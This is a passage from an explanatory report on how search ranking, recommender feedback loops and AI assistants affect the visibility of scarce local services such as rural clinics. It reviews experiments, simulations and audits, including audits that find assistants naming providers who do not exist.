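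The researchers tested this on 786 online workers, who each chose one picture from a list of 20 cat and dog pictures. The dog pictures started at the bottom. For half of the groups, the most-clicked pictures moved to the top of the list, while the order stayed fixed for the rest.

| Number of dog pictures | Share of clicks on dogs, order by popularity | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
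| 3 | 71% | 27% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% |
| 17 | 53% | 44% |

When popularity decided the order, three dog pictures together attracted more clicks than 17 did. That is about 24% of all clicks per picture, compared with 3%. The combined share was highest with eight dog pictures, which Germano and colleagues attribute to an unusually high number of dog lovers in that group.

Each row of the table compares two groups of about 100 people, and each group produced a single history. Music Lab showed how much separate histories can differ by chance, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. The researchers' simulations, which used the same mix of people in every group, gave 75% for three pictures and 47% for 17, which supports the general pattern.

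More than half of the participants called themselves dog people, and anyone could reach a dog picture by scrolling down. If the page had shown only the top three pictures, which were all cats, the dog pictures could never have moved up.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

These results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, obtain both kinds of effect from one model. When people's attention to higher-ranked websites is strong enough, a website that starts higher pulls further and further ahead of another that offers the same information. Yet the websites offering that information can attract more visits in total when there are few of them than when there are many. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used computer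 simulations of recommendation and found that individuals' choices could become more varied while total demand often concentrated on popular items.

Whether a scarce item gains or loses visibility depends most on whether people can still reach it when it ranks low. The dog pictures recovered because people could scroll to them. In the model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, an item outside the initial selection never recovered. The outcome also depends on whether enough people want that particular item and can recognize it. If people respond only to position, as in the appendix on frozen rankings, scarcity gives an item no advantage.

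The other big difference is whether the software receives any information that its own ranking did not produce. Gupta and colleagues prove their result for people who cite only what the program recommends, and the police in the simplest urn model get information only from their own officer. Outside information greatly weakens the loop, as do scores based on rates instead of counts. A company could estimate the resulting gain on its own system, but no one can calculate it from these models.

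### An area with only one clinic

Applying these models to an underserved area gives only an untested argument, because Google owns the click records needed to check it. Rank is relative, and a sole clinic has no rival clinic that could overtake it. If searches in its area fall from 20 a month to five, its share of the clicks that go to clinics stays at 100% at any loop gain.

Competition between clinics should therefore do the most damage where there are more clinics than the map has room to show. That is more likely in a city, where a searcher who misses one clinic can go to another. If an area's only clinic disappears from the map, something other than a rival clinic must have removed it.

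The software might apply a minimum threshold, leaving out any listing whose score or number of clicks is too low, even if there is nothing better to show. A small population would then be a handicap in itself, because the absolute level of use would matter. A clinic that fell below the threshold would get no more clicks from the map, so it could not get back above it. This could produce the loop that Mejova and colleagues suggested, but there is no public evidence that Google applies such a threshold to clinics.

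A substitute could also take the clinic's place, since crisis pregnancy centers and general clinics compete with it for spots on the map, as they seem to have done in Joplin. The work on cats and dogs gives some reason for optimism. Suppose that six of ten searchers want an abortion clinic and click the only one, while the other four each click a different center. The clinic then leads each center by six clicks to one. But it gets this lead only if it is on the map to begin with and people can tell it from a center. If a center's name makes it look like an abortion clinic, some of the six will click the center, and the software may record those clicks as successes.

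The search engine could also learn to leave out the map if people in an area rarely click on maps for these queries. Every clinic would then lose its place on the map, whatever its rank. It is unknown whether Google's software does this. The wording of a query can also remove the map without any loop, as it did in the audit when the program added a place name.

Finally, the software might rely on a model trained on pooled data from elsewhere. The model could learn from cities, where people have closer options, that few people choose a clinic 70 miles away, and then rank distant clinics low even where nothing is closer. Clicks from one rural county would hardly change this, so the county would have no loop of its own. A loop could still form across rural areas if people in hundreds of counties gave up searching, leaving the model with even less data about what they needed. More clicks in any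 one county would then do little to bring its clinic back.

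## What do simulations of recommender systems show?

Researchers who cannot observe a feedback loop on a real platform can simulate one. In these simulations, a recommender (a ranking system that picks items for each person, usually without a query) shows items to simulated people and learns from what they choose. The simulations below concern films, songs, products and places to visit. In principle, they can distinguish an imbalance that grows from one that stays constant. But their results may not apply to someone looking for a clinic, who behaves very differently from someone choosing a song.

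### How to build a loop

Most of these simulations follow the same steps:

1. The researchers take records of real choices, such as several months of purchases, or invent the people and items.
2. They train a recommender on this data, and it produces a list of suggestions for each person.
3. A rule decides what each simulated person chooses. For example, people might pick from the list half of the time and choose independently the other half.
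4. The program adds these choices to the data.
5. The recommender retrains on the enlarged data and makes new lists, and the program returns to step 3.

Researchers use simulations mainly because companies own the data and, as Pappalardo and colleagues note, rarely share it. Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2025) add in *The Urban Impact of AI* that the European Union published its detailed rules for giving approved researchers access to platform data only in July 2025. By then, no outside researchers had been able to test experimentally how recommendations of places affect a city.

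A simulation can also run through two years of choices quickly, and *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that it poses no ethical risk to participants. Hiding real rural clinics for a year to study the effects would be unethical. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) emphasizes that simulations also let researchers create two worlds that differ in only one respect.

However, a simulation shows only what would follow from a given set of assumptions. The feedback loop is one of those assumptions, so a simulation can't show that Google has one. The outcome also depends heavily on the recommender, how often people follow its recommendations, and the choice rule. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different choice rule changed the predicted diversity considerably.

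### Training once and training repeatedly

An early simulation study, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018), compared training a recommender once with retraining it every round. It simulated communities of 100 people, in which each item had a fixed usefulness to each person. In every round, ten new items appeared and each person chose one item. The single training took place after 50 rounds. The repeated training began after ten rounds and continued in each of the remaining 90.

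The researchers built position bias into the simulation. Simulated users chose the item with the best combination of perceived usefulness and rank. An item in second place counted for 57% as much as it would have in first place, and one in tenth place for 16%.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random suggestions and with an ideal recommender that was given the true usefulness of every item. To test whether people were becoming more alike, they paired each person with the one the recommender rated most similar and measured how much the pair's choices overlapped. Some overlap is good, since people with similar tastes should like similar things, so they looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

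After a single round of training, the excess overlap was small and soon disappeared, but with repeated training it kept growing for all four recommenders, without a matching gain in usefulness. Chaney and colleagues found that people who got less out of the recommendations tended to have more excess overlap with their closest match. People with unusual tastes may have lost the most, because a recommender that summarizes everyone's tastes with a few broad patterns represents theirs poorly.

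This is fairly good evidence that a recommender's distortions can grow when it repeatedly learns from its own effects. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the two versions also differed in how long people chose without a trained recommender. The simulated people could also judge about 98% of an item's usefulness themselves, so the recommender could add little information. The result mainly concerns how similar people's choices become, whereas a clinic's exposure depends on how choices are distributed across listings. Chaney and colleagues found that two recommenders could make people's choices equally similar while concentrating use on popular items to different degrees.

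### Purchases and music

Barlacchi and colleagues started from 2018–2020 purchase histories volunteered by American Amazon customers and 2006–2008 listening histories from the music site Last.fm. After dropping people who were not active enough, they had 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners.

The researchers trained eight recommenders on the first months of data and then simulated two years, retraining every month. Each day, a simulated person made as many choices as the real person had made. A set share of these choices, the adoption rate (0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%), came from a list of 20 recommendations. For the rest, simulated people chose items that were popular at the time (40%), items they had chosen before (40%) and random unfamiliar ones (20%).

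Within each simulation, the variety of individual people's habits fell from month to month with all eight recommenders. At the end of the two years, people who had followed more recommendations still often had more varied habits, especially on Last.fm. Following more recommendations gave people a more varied start but did not stop the decline, so this final difference does not show that the loop broadens people's tastes.

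The decline occurred at every adoption rate, including zero, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. People who keep returning to popular items and old favorites will narrow their habits even without a recommender.

The effect on items was less consistent. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few items get most of the use. On Amazon, concentration generally rose with the adoption rate. It rose most with SpectralCF, a recommender that uses patterns in the whole network of people and items, from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm, concentration changed little. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from existing listeners.

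In the Amazon simulation with SpectralCF, for example, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of "coffee" by 36% and reduced purchases of "electrical outlet" by 86%.

The Amazon items in the simulation appear to have been categories of product, although the paper does not say so. (It does specify that the Last.fm items were artists.) The original Amazon data contained 939,082 products in 1,871 categories, but the simulation had only 1,448 items, with names like "coffee". If they were categories, the result shows shoppers moving from one type of product to another, not one seller of coffee displacing another. It would then be weak evidence about competition between listings for the same service.

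### Narrow from the start, or narrower each month?

Concentration can be high because a feedback loop increased it or because the recommender was narrow to begin with. The paper's tests suggest that initial narrowness explains much of the Amazon result. The three recommenders whose concentration rose most sharply with adoption already covered little of the catalog before the simulation started. SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the items, or about 25 of the 1,448, and the other two covered 4% and 7%. The remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. Narrowness is not the whole explanation, because seven of the eight recommenders covered only 7% to 26% of the artists on Last.fm, where concentration hardly changed.

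Concentration on Amazon also rose quickly at first and then more slowly. A reinforcing loop that settles down could produce this curve, but so could a constant bias if concentration is measured over the whole accumulated history, as Barlacchi and colleagues did in at least part of their analysis. Suppose two items start with 50 purchases each, and every month another 100 purchases split 90 to 10. The first item's share of all purchases so far is 70% after one month, 77% after two and 80% after three. It keeps rising toward 90% even though the recommender's bias stays the same.

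Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach avoid this problem in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, a workshop paper from May 2026. They counted how many different items the current lists contained, across all users, in each of about 50 rounds. Unlike an accumulated total, this count can fall, and it fell over time with several recommenders, including two of the more accurate ones. Some items recommended early on later appeared on nobody's list.

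Holzleitner and colleagues tested eight recommenders and a list of the most popular items on four sets of ratings: two of films, one of music and one of consumer products. In each round, every person received 30 suggestions, chose one at random and usually rated it highly. Because the choice was random, position bias played no part, and the feedback loop depended only on which items were suggested.

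Choices became more concentrated in every case except one, a neural recommender on the smallest set of film ratings, which spread choices more evenly as the rounds went on. The bias toward popular items varied much more between recommenders. One recommender, iALS, mostly avoided the biggest hits but also almost never recommended the least popular items. A search engine could likewise look fair when judged by the average popularity of its results while leaving out the listings that hardly anyone uses.

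The researchers also tested two ways of reordering the lists to promote less popular items. On the larger film dataset, both corrections worked throughout the simulation if they were strong enough. On the product ratings, where people had rated a much smaller share of the items, the benefit was sometimes slight. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) argues that success in a simulation does not guarantee success in reality, but that failure in one should count as strong evidence against a system. By that reasoning, the weak result on the product ratings deserves more attention, because scarce services also have sparse data.

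The feedback loop in this simulation was unrealistically strong because every new choice came from a recommendation. On the product data, 50 rounds added about 424,000 simulated ratings to 300,000 real ones, so by the end the recommenders were learning mostly from ratings that their own recommendations had produced.

### Places in New York and Tokyo

The study by Mauro and colleagues is closer to local services, because its items are restaurants, shops and other places that people have to travel to. The data came from Foursquare, an app on which people recorded where they went. In New York, 1,083 people made 166,306 visits to 23,459 places between April 2012 and February 2013. The researchers trained seven recommenders on the first 210 days and simulated the remaining 94 days, retraining the recommenders every week.

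The simulation kept the time and type of each real visit and changed only the place. If someone went to a restaurant on Friday evening, the simulated person also went to a restaurant then. At a set adoption rate, simulated people chose from the highest-scoring places of that type within a realistic distance. Otherwise, they returned to a place they knew or tried a new one.

With most of the recommenders, individuals spread their visits more evenly, but visits across the city as a whole became concentrated in fewer places. The effect was strongest with MultiVAE, a neural network that predicts choices from a compressed summary of each person's history. When everyone followed its recommendations all the time, the Gini coefficient for places was 0.7, which is 47% higher than without recommendations. Visits moved from the outer boroughs toward Midtown and Lower Manhattan. With ItemKNN, which suggests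 places similar to those a person has already visited, the coefficient was about 7% lower than without recommendations. The results for Tokyo were similar.

ItemKNN's result shows that a recommender can learn from its own effects without concentrating use. The choice of software can determine whether use becomes more or less concentrated.

Mauro and colleagues also divided places into ten equal groups by popularity. The most popular tenth had 33% of the links between people and places in the original data. In the simulation with MultiVAE, it received 57% of people's first visits to new places. These figures are not quite comparable, because the 33% covers every place a person went and the 57% covers only new ones. It would be better to compare the 57% with the same share for simulated people who ignored recommendations. Mauro and colleagues do compare Gini coefficients in this way, and those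 also show concentration, so the recommender probably does concentrate visits, even if the jump from 33% to 57% exaggerates the effect.

It is less clear that the loop caused the concentration. The researchers tried both daily and weekly retraining, and the effects were slightly stronger with weekly retraining. If each round of learning made the bias worse, one might expect daily retraining to have the stronger effects. The researchers suggest that longer gaps between updates give the software more time to amplify old biases. That may be right, but MultiVAE could also have favored popular places from the first day. A version that never retrained, like the one Chaney and colleagues used, would help settle whether the loop was the cause.

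The simulated people always found somewhere to go. If there were too few places of the right type nearby, the program searched a broader category, so a person who wanted sushi might end up at another kind of restaurant. If that failed too, it sent the person to the nearest place of the right type, however far away. So the program might send someone looking for an abortion clinic to a dentist and record an ordinary visit.

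*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulates four large American cities. It accounts for how many people each place can hold, and examines the disappearance of places and how much people of different incomes mix. Limited capacity could dampen a loop, because a full restaurant sends customers to its competitors. A loop's effects could become permanent if places disappear, as when a clinic closes for lack of patients.

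### Five kinds of loop

The kind of feedback loop varies between simulations. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds by what the software's decision changes. The examples in the last column apply this scheme to clinics.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People who find no clinic stop searching |
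| Individual | What people want or believe | People conclude that care is unavailable |
| Feature | The records that the next prediction uses | A searcher's history contains no clicks on clinics |
| Outcome | The response itself | A low position makes a click less likely |
| Model | Which cases the software can learn from | The software gets no data about clinics it never shows |

Pagan and colleagues classify the simulation by Chaney and colleagues as a feature loop. By Pagan and colleagues' definitions, it arguably also has a model loop, as do the simulations of shopping, ratings and city visits, because recommendations influence the retraining data in all four. None of the four has a sampling loop, since the same people keep choosing until the simulation ends. The suspected clinic loop may require a sampling loop, because it depends on people giving up.

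Pagan and colleagues simulated each kind of feedback loop separately on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users and one item to recommend. For the sampling loop, they assumed that one group of users was less interested in the item on average, and that anyone who did not get the recommendation left. The less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89 and then stayed at about that size. The software did not begin with a bias against this group. However, the researchers replaced each person who left with a new user, who was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. This helped the larger group grow and kept the total number of users from falling.

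The feature loop reduced bias. Here the two groups were equally interested, but the software's records initially understated one group's interest. The error disappeared as the software collected accurate new information. Similarly, if a search engine underestimates a rural clinic, accurate records of how people respond should raise the clinic's score, but only if the clinic appears in the results.

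The model loop delayed learning about the less interested group. The software could learn only from people it recommended the item to, so its predictions quickly became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for the other. The poor predictions eventually improved because random variation in the records occasionally led the software to recommend the item to people in the less interested group, which worked like accidental exploration.

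With the outcome loop, more data did not help. A recommendation made people more likely to click, and the lack of one made them less likely to. The software learned to predict clicks correctly, but it overestimated one group's real interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and underestimated the other's by the same amount. The predictions came true partly because of the recommendations, which makes this a small version of O'Neil's self-perpetuating model.

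### What the simulations leave out

| Simulation | Starting data | How people choose | Can they choose nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Invented | By usefulness and rank | No |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Purchases and music | From a list or independently | No |
| Mauro and colleagues | Visits in two cities | From a list or independently | No |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Ratings | At random from a list | No |
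| Pagan and colleagues | Invented | By interest in one item | Yes, they can decline to click |

The first four simulations fix the number of choices, so a choice that one item loses always goes to another. They can therefore show use shifting between items but not disappearing, which is the harm that matters most when a service is scarce. Chaney and colleagues mention, but do not use, a minimum level of appeal below which a person chooses nothing. Pagan and colleagues let people ignore the item, but their platform has no competing items, and in the sampling loop a new user replaces anyone who leaves.

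None of the five compares areas with many providers to areas with few. The New York data come closest, since Manhattan has more places than the outer boroughs, but the researchers did not examine whether people in poorly supplied neighborhoods fared worse. Most of the simulations follow the same people through many choices, whereas a feedback loop affecting clinics would have to arise from the choices of different people. The findings about individual variety therefore hardly apply to clinics, though those about concentration are more relevant.

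Researchers often remove the rarest items before the simulation begins, because recommenders need some data to work with. Holzleitner and colleagues kept only songs and listeners with at least five positive ratings. This and other filtering reduced the catalog from 456,992 songs to 8,594, removing the songs that are the closest equivalent to a clinic that almost nobody has clicked on.

No one has checked the simulated loops in these studies against what happened on a real platform. The researchers did check how well the recommenders predicted real choices at the start. For 28% of people in New York, the best recommender's 20 suggestions included a place they later visited. But a recommender can pass such a test even if the simulation's later rounds look nothing like reality. Mauro and colleagues describe their work as a what-if analysis and offer its results as conjectures to test on platforms.

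Another difficulty, which Chaney and colleagues pointed out, is that earlier recommendations have already influenced the real data used to start a simulation. Their example is MovieLens, a film site with its own recommender, whose ratings Holzleitner and colleagues later used. Amazon's customers had likewise seen Amazon's suggestions before the simulation began. An adoption rate of zero therefore does not show what people would have done in a world without recommenders.

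A simulation of the clinic loop would start with regions that have, say, one, three and thirty clinics, which compete with crisis pregnancy centers and general clinics for three places on a map. Each searcher would be new, and one who saw no clinic could try a larger city, ask a doctor or give up. The software would learn only from recorded engagement, and the researchers would vary how it scores listings and whether it combines data from different regions. They would also run each version without learning from clicks, to distinguish a growing gap from a constant one. No study discussed so far measures how often people give up after a poor search, so the researchers would have to try a range of rates to find how high the rate must be before the loop appears.

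## What changes when an AI assistant picks the names?

Someone who looks for a doctor with a search engine gets a ranked list and can keep scrolling. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini often gives only three or four names. The providers it leaves out get no exposure, like a clinic ranked fourth on a map that shows three.

The assistant can answer from memory, using patterns its language model learned from text during training. Those patterns are far more likely to include a hospital that thousands of web pages mention than a doctor with one directory entry. The assistant can also search the web and take names from the pages it finds. Either way, a provider's exposure depends on how much people have written about it, not only on clicks.

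When the assistant searches, ordinary search ranking still matters because it affects which pages the assistant finds. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a Gemini model working with Google's usual ranking system writes AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many Google results pages. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) looked at websites that had blocked Google from some AI uses of their content. The summaries cited these sites 43% of the time when they ranked in the top ten and 12% of the time when they ranked 11th to 20th. Lower-ranked sites also tend to be smaller, so rank may not explain the whole difference. But a clinic that loses its place in the ordinary results could well drop out of the summary too.

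### Doctors and nursing homes

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked AI models to recommend primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. Official registries list the real providers of all four services, so the researchers could check whether each recommended name existed in the right city.

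A proprietary model, gpt-5.6-terra, answered the same everyday questions with and without web search. The table shows how many of the names it gave matched a real provider.

| | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When it answered from memory, 4% of the doctors it named matched a real clinician, and even that figure overstates its accuracy. Every question asked for primary care, but only 11.4% of the matched doctors worked in it, close to the 13.5% share among all clinicians in the registry. The model had apparently made up common names that some real clinicians happened to share. Of the 9,081 nursing homes it recommended, five matched a real one.

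The true rates are somewhat higher, because the main test counted suburban providers as missing. When Ibrahim and Zaki included the suburbs, the match rate with web search rose to 67.8% for doctors.

An invented doctor would break the suspected loop at a different point than an empty map would. An assistant without web search may give a woman who needs a clinic three names, perhaps with street addresses, and she learns they are wrong only when she tries to make an appointment. She might then give up, or look elsewhere because she now believes such clinics exist. Ibrahim and Zaki studied the answers but not what people did with them.

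Web search also removed most of the disadvantage of smaller cities. When the proprietary model answered from memory, its match rate for doctors fell from 16.3% in the largest third of metropolitan areas to 9.5% in the smallest third, and its rate for advisory firms fell from 53.4% to 36.6%. With web search, the rates for doctors, nursing homes and firms hardly varied with city size, though the rate for hospitals still declined mildly in smaller areas. In a stricter test that accounted for the repeated questions about each place, the gap in answers from memory remained for firms but became uncertain for doctors.

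This is good news for McAllen, Texas, but it is little evidence about rural areas, which Ibrahim and Zaki did not test. The smallest places in their study had roughly 600,000 residents. A match rate also measures only whether the recommended names are real. An assistant that recommended the same three real doctors to everyone in a city would score 100%, no matter how many others it left out.

The nursing home results are the most encouraging for small providers. With web search, the model recommended homes that averaged 4.44 out of 5 stars in Medicare's ratings, compared with 2.88 for all homes in the same areas. More than a third of its citations for nursing homes were to government websites, mostly Medicare's own comparison site. An official registry lists a home whether or not anyone has clicked on it or written about it, so it is the kind of outside information that weakens a feedback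 loop. For doctors, only 0.3% of the citations were to government sites. The model relied on hospital marketing and appointment-booking pages, where a small independent practice may not appear.

### News in Latin America

A study of news seems at first to contradict the finding that web search helps smaller places. For *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 1,901 events from the spring of 2025 in nine countries and sent them to three search engines and four AI models with web search. For a local user who asked in the local language, 41.3% of the news outlets in the average search engine's results were from the country where the event took place. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

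Ibrahim and Zaki compared an assistant that searches the web to the same assistant answering from memory, while Kerche and colleagues compared web-searching assistants to ordinary search engines. Web search can greatly improve an assistant and still leave it with fewer local sources than a search engine. The subject also matters, because a patient in Denver needs a doctor in or near Denver, but a newspaper in Madrid can report on an election in Peru.

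In the Latin American data, countries with more registered websites generally had a higher domestic share on both search engines and AI models. The assistants therefore mostly reproduced a shortage already present in search results, often making it slightly worse. The choice of search engine could matter more than the switch to an assistant. In Peru, Google's domestic share differed from Bing's and Yahoo's by more than 20 points.

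The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also several generations old, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

### How the assistant learns where someone is

An assistant can find a nearby clinic only if it has the user's approximate location. An app can give the assistant the user's city, or the assistant can infer a location from the internet connection. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tested how this works by asking ChatGPT and Gemini 300 questions from different places in October 2026.

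ChatGPT used the city the app declared and ignored the location of the internet connection. For questions such as "best plumber near me", it included the city in all of its search queries, and 96% of the businesses it recommended appeared in results for only one of the 15 American cities tested. When the app declared no location, ChatGPT usually asked for a ZIP code or city. Gemini ignored the declared location and used the connection only to identify the country. It gave users in New York and Los Angeles much the same sources, and its queries never named a city.

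Both methods could fail someone in an underserved area. ChatGPT might search for clinics in "Joplin Missouri" and miss the one in Fayetteville because its website doesn't mention Joplin. Or it might find a directory that lists the nearest clinic for every town. Chen and Koudas's two closest cities were 293 kilometers (182 miles) apart, so their results don't show how ChatGPT handles a clinic one or two counties away. A rural Gemini user may have to type the name of her town to get a local answer. However, the researchers used small models through developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may locate people more precisely.

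### Much reviewed or well liked?

Restaurants are a convenient test of what gets a business named, because Google Maps shows each one's review count and rating. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the recommended restaurants with a random sample from official inspection lists. The typical restaurant in that sample had 357 reviews, and the average rating was 4.42 stars.

| | Number of reviews | Rating |
|---|---|---|
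| Open-weight model, from memory | 5.3 times the typical number | +0.07 stars |
| Proprietary model, from memory | 3.6 times | +0.10 stars |
| Proprietary model, with web search | 2.9 times | +0.11 stars |
| Google Maps results | 4.8 times | +0.17 stars |

The models strongly favored restaurants with many reviews and only slightly favored those with better reviews. Assistants did not introduce the preference for heavily reviewed restaurants, since Google Maps favored them more than the proprietary model did. A little-known restaurant might even do better with an assistant that has web search than with Google Maps.

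Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, tried to count every café, restaurant and bar in two tourist areas of Bali and found 4,776. He asked four assistants with web search for recommendations 2,208 times. They gave more than 12,000 valid recommendations, enough to name every place twice, but never mentioned 85.6% of the places. Places with more reviews, their own website, published prices and mentions on other websites were more likely to be named. Star ratings made no clear difference to whether a place was named, but among those named, places with better ratings were more likely to come first. Pitenin's employer, Norly, which has a commercial interest in the subject, funded the study, though he registered his analysis plan in advance.

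An assistant can omit a name even when it has information about it. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, gave five models a list of 100 real restaurants and asked each to choose ten, repeating this for 320 imaginary customers in each of 304 neighborhoods. Random selection would have included practically every restaurant at least once, but on average 41.5% were never chosen. The number of Yelp reviews predicted selection far better than the rating, and better than the number of actual visitors.

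This last result shows the difference between written coverage and use. McDonald's has many customers, but few of them write much about it online. Chen and colleagues calculated that if people let the models make a tenth of their dining decisions, chains would lose visits and independent restaurants would gain an average of about $14,000 each per year.

The same distinction could be a problem for abortion clinics. Patients may not want to write publicly about an abortion, so a busy clinic could have few reviews. A crisis pregnancy center can publish as many web pages as it likes without treating anyone. None of these studies tested whether assistants confuse such centers with clinics.

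### Can a loop close through text?

An assistant could in principle create a feedback loop that runs through writing instead of clicks:

named by an assistant → more visitors → more reviews and other text → named again

Chen and colleagues describe such a loop and argue that the conditions for it exist, but they did not test it. The evidence is stronger for some steps of the loop than for others.

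The best evidence that a recommendation brings visitors comes from *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), which used volunteers' browsing records and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study looked at people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it. Within a week, 7.2% of them searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks, and 5.5% visited its website, compared with 3.1%. Searches for competing brands that the same answers left out rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers work for Scrunch AI, the company that runs the tracking panel, and the recommendations were not randomly assigned. The brands were also well-known consumer names, so a recommendation for an obscure clinic could have a larger or smaller effect.

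These people often went from the assistant to Google and searched for the brand by name. Google would then record a click for a business they had not discovered through its rankings. Such clicks could help the business in ordinary search too, although a click after a search for a clinic's name may not improve the clinic's rank for "abortion clinic near me".

I found no direct evidence that the extra visitors write more reviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), a study of Reddit, comes closest. Google's AI Overviews can cite most Reddit communities but not those with adult content, which served as a comparison group. After Google extended AI Overviews to more countries in August 2024, comments in the communities it could cite rose by 12.0% relative to the others. So exposure in an AI summary can lead people to write more. But small and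 medium-sized communities had the largest proportional gains, the opposite of what a loop that favors the already popular would produce. Google's AI Mode, which arrived later and lets people ask follow-up questions, largely eliminated the gain in discussions of personal experience.

Many studies find that AI assistants are more likely to name places with more written coverage, but the evidence is mostly correlational. A restaurant with thousands of reviews may also be in many guidebooks, and either could be the reason a model recommends it. Pitenin cites an experiment in which rewriting a web page made it up to 40% more visible in AI answers. He also cites a later review, according to which this works only if the assistant already retrieves the page.

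Randomness in the answers could dampen the loop. Chen and Koudas found that when they sent ChatGPT the same "near me" question twice from the same place, only 23% of the names appeared both times. This variation means more businesses are named occasionally, like the accidental exploration in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues. But the mentions seem to rotate within a limited group, since most places in Bali were never named. Asking a different assistant may not help much. All five models in the study by Chen and colleagues left out the same 18.8% of restaurants, compared with the 2.0% we would expect if their omissions were unrelated.

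Pitenin repeated his questions after two weeks and found no more change than between two runs on the same day, but two weeks is far too short to rule out a loop. New reviews can affect an assistant's web searches within days, but its memory changes only when the company trains a new model. A loop through memory would therefore advance only with each new model, and an audit would need to cover several models to detect it.

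### Fewer clicks for everyone

AI summaries also affect the older loop, because people who have read an answer have less reason to click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time.

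Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of questions than others, which could account for part of that difference. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by recruiting 1,065 people to install a browser extension that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people made 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it, a drop of 38%. People who saw summaries did not search more often to make up for it. The Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that those who still clicked did not stay longer on the websites.

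AI summaries are common in health searches. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found them on 84% of results pages for 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. Most of those queries were full questions, though, and Google may show a summary less often for a search like "abortion clinic near me".

If every listing loses the same proportion of its clicks, their order and the loop gain need not change. But the click records of small places become less reliable. Suppose five people a month see a clinic's listing and one in five clicks it. The clinic collects ten clicks in ten months. If summaries cut its clicks by 38%, collecting ten takes about 16 months, longer than the 13 months of data that Google's Navboost system uses. A popular listing in a city loses more clicks but still has enough for a reliable record.

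Summaries may not reduce clicks equally for all results, however. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the top three results lost the most clicks, but they also had the most to begin with, so this doesn't show that they lost a larger share than lower results. If they did lose a larger share, summaries would weaken the old loop by reducing the advantage of being at the top.

Assistants outside the search engine take away clicks in another way, because Google may have no record of the question. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, according to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026). In the paper's own data, from October 2024 to July 2025, only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many of the ChatGPT sessions had nothing to do with finding a website, so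 the comparison exaggerates the difference for someone who needs a clinic.

Advertisers seem to avoid this loss. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on ads when a summary appeared. If this also holds for abortion searches, clinics' websites would lose visitors from the ordinary results, while crisis pregnancy centers would keep those who come through their ads.

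## How can a platform test for the loop and break it?

The company that runs a search engine, unlike Mejova and colleagues, can change how often people see a clinic's listing and measure how the listing's clicks, score and rank change. If extra exposure now leads to more exposure later, the company has found both the loop and a way to lift a neglected listing. The tools for detecting the loop and weakening it are therefore largely the same.

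### A temporary boost

The most direct test is an experiment. The company identifies underserved areas, picks half of them at random, and temporarily gives one little-seen listing in each of those areas extra exposure. After the boost ends, it compares these listings' exposure with that of similar listings in the other half.

Suppose the boosted listings get an average of 100 extra showings, and in the next round they still get 40 more than the others. The loop gain is 40 / 100, or 0.4. Those 40 showings lead to another 16, then about 6, and the total approaches 100 / (1 − 0.4), or about 167. If the 100 showings led to 110 more, the gain would be 1.1 and the advantage would grow each round.

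| Loop gain | During the boost | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 16 | 6 | 167 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | Keeps growing |

In practice the growth would stop once the listing appeared in every relevant search. (This version of the gain counts showings, while the earlier model used odds, but the two agree for small changes around a steady state.)

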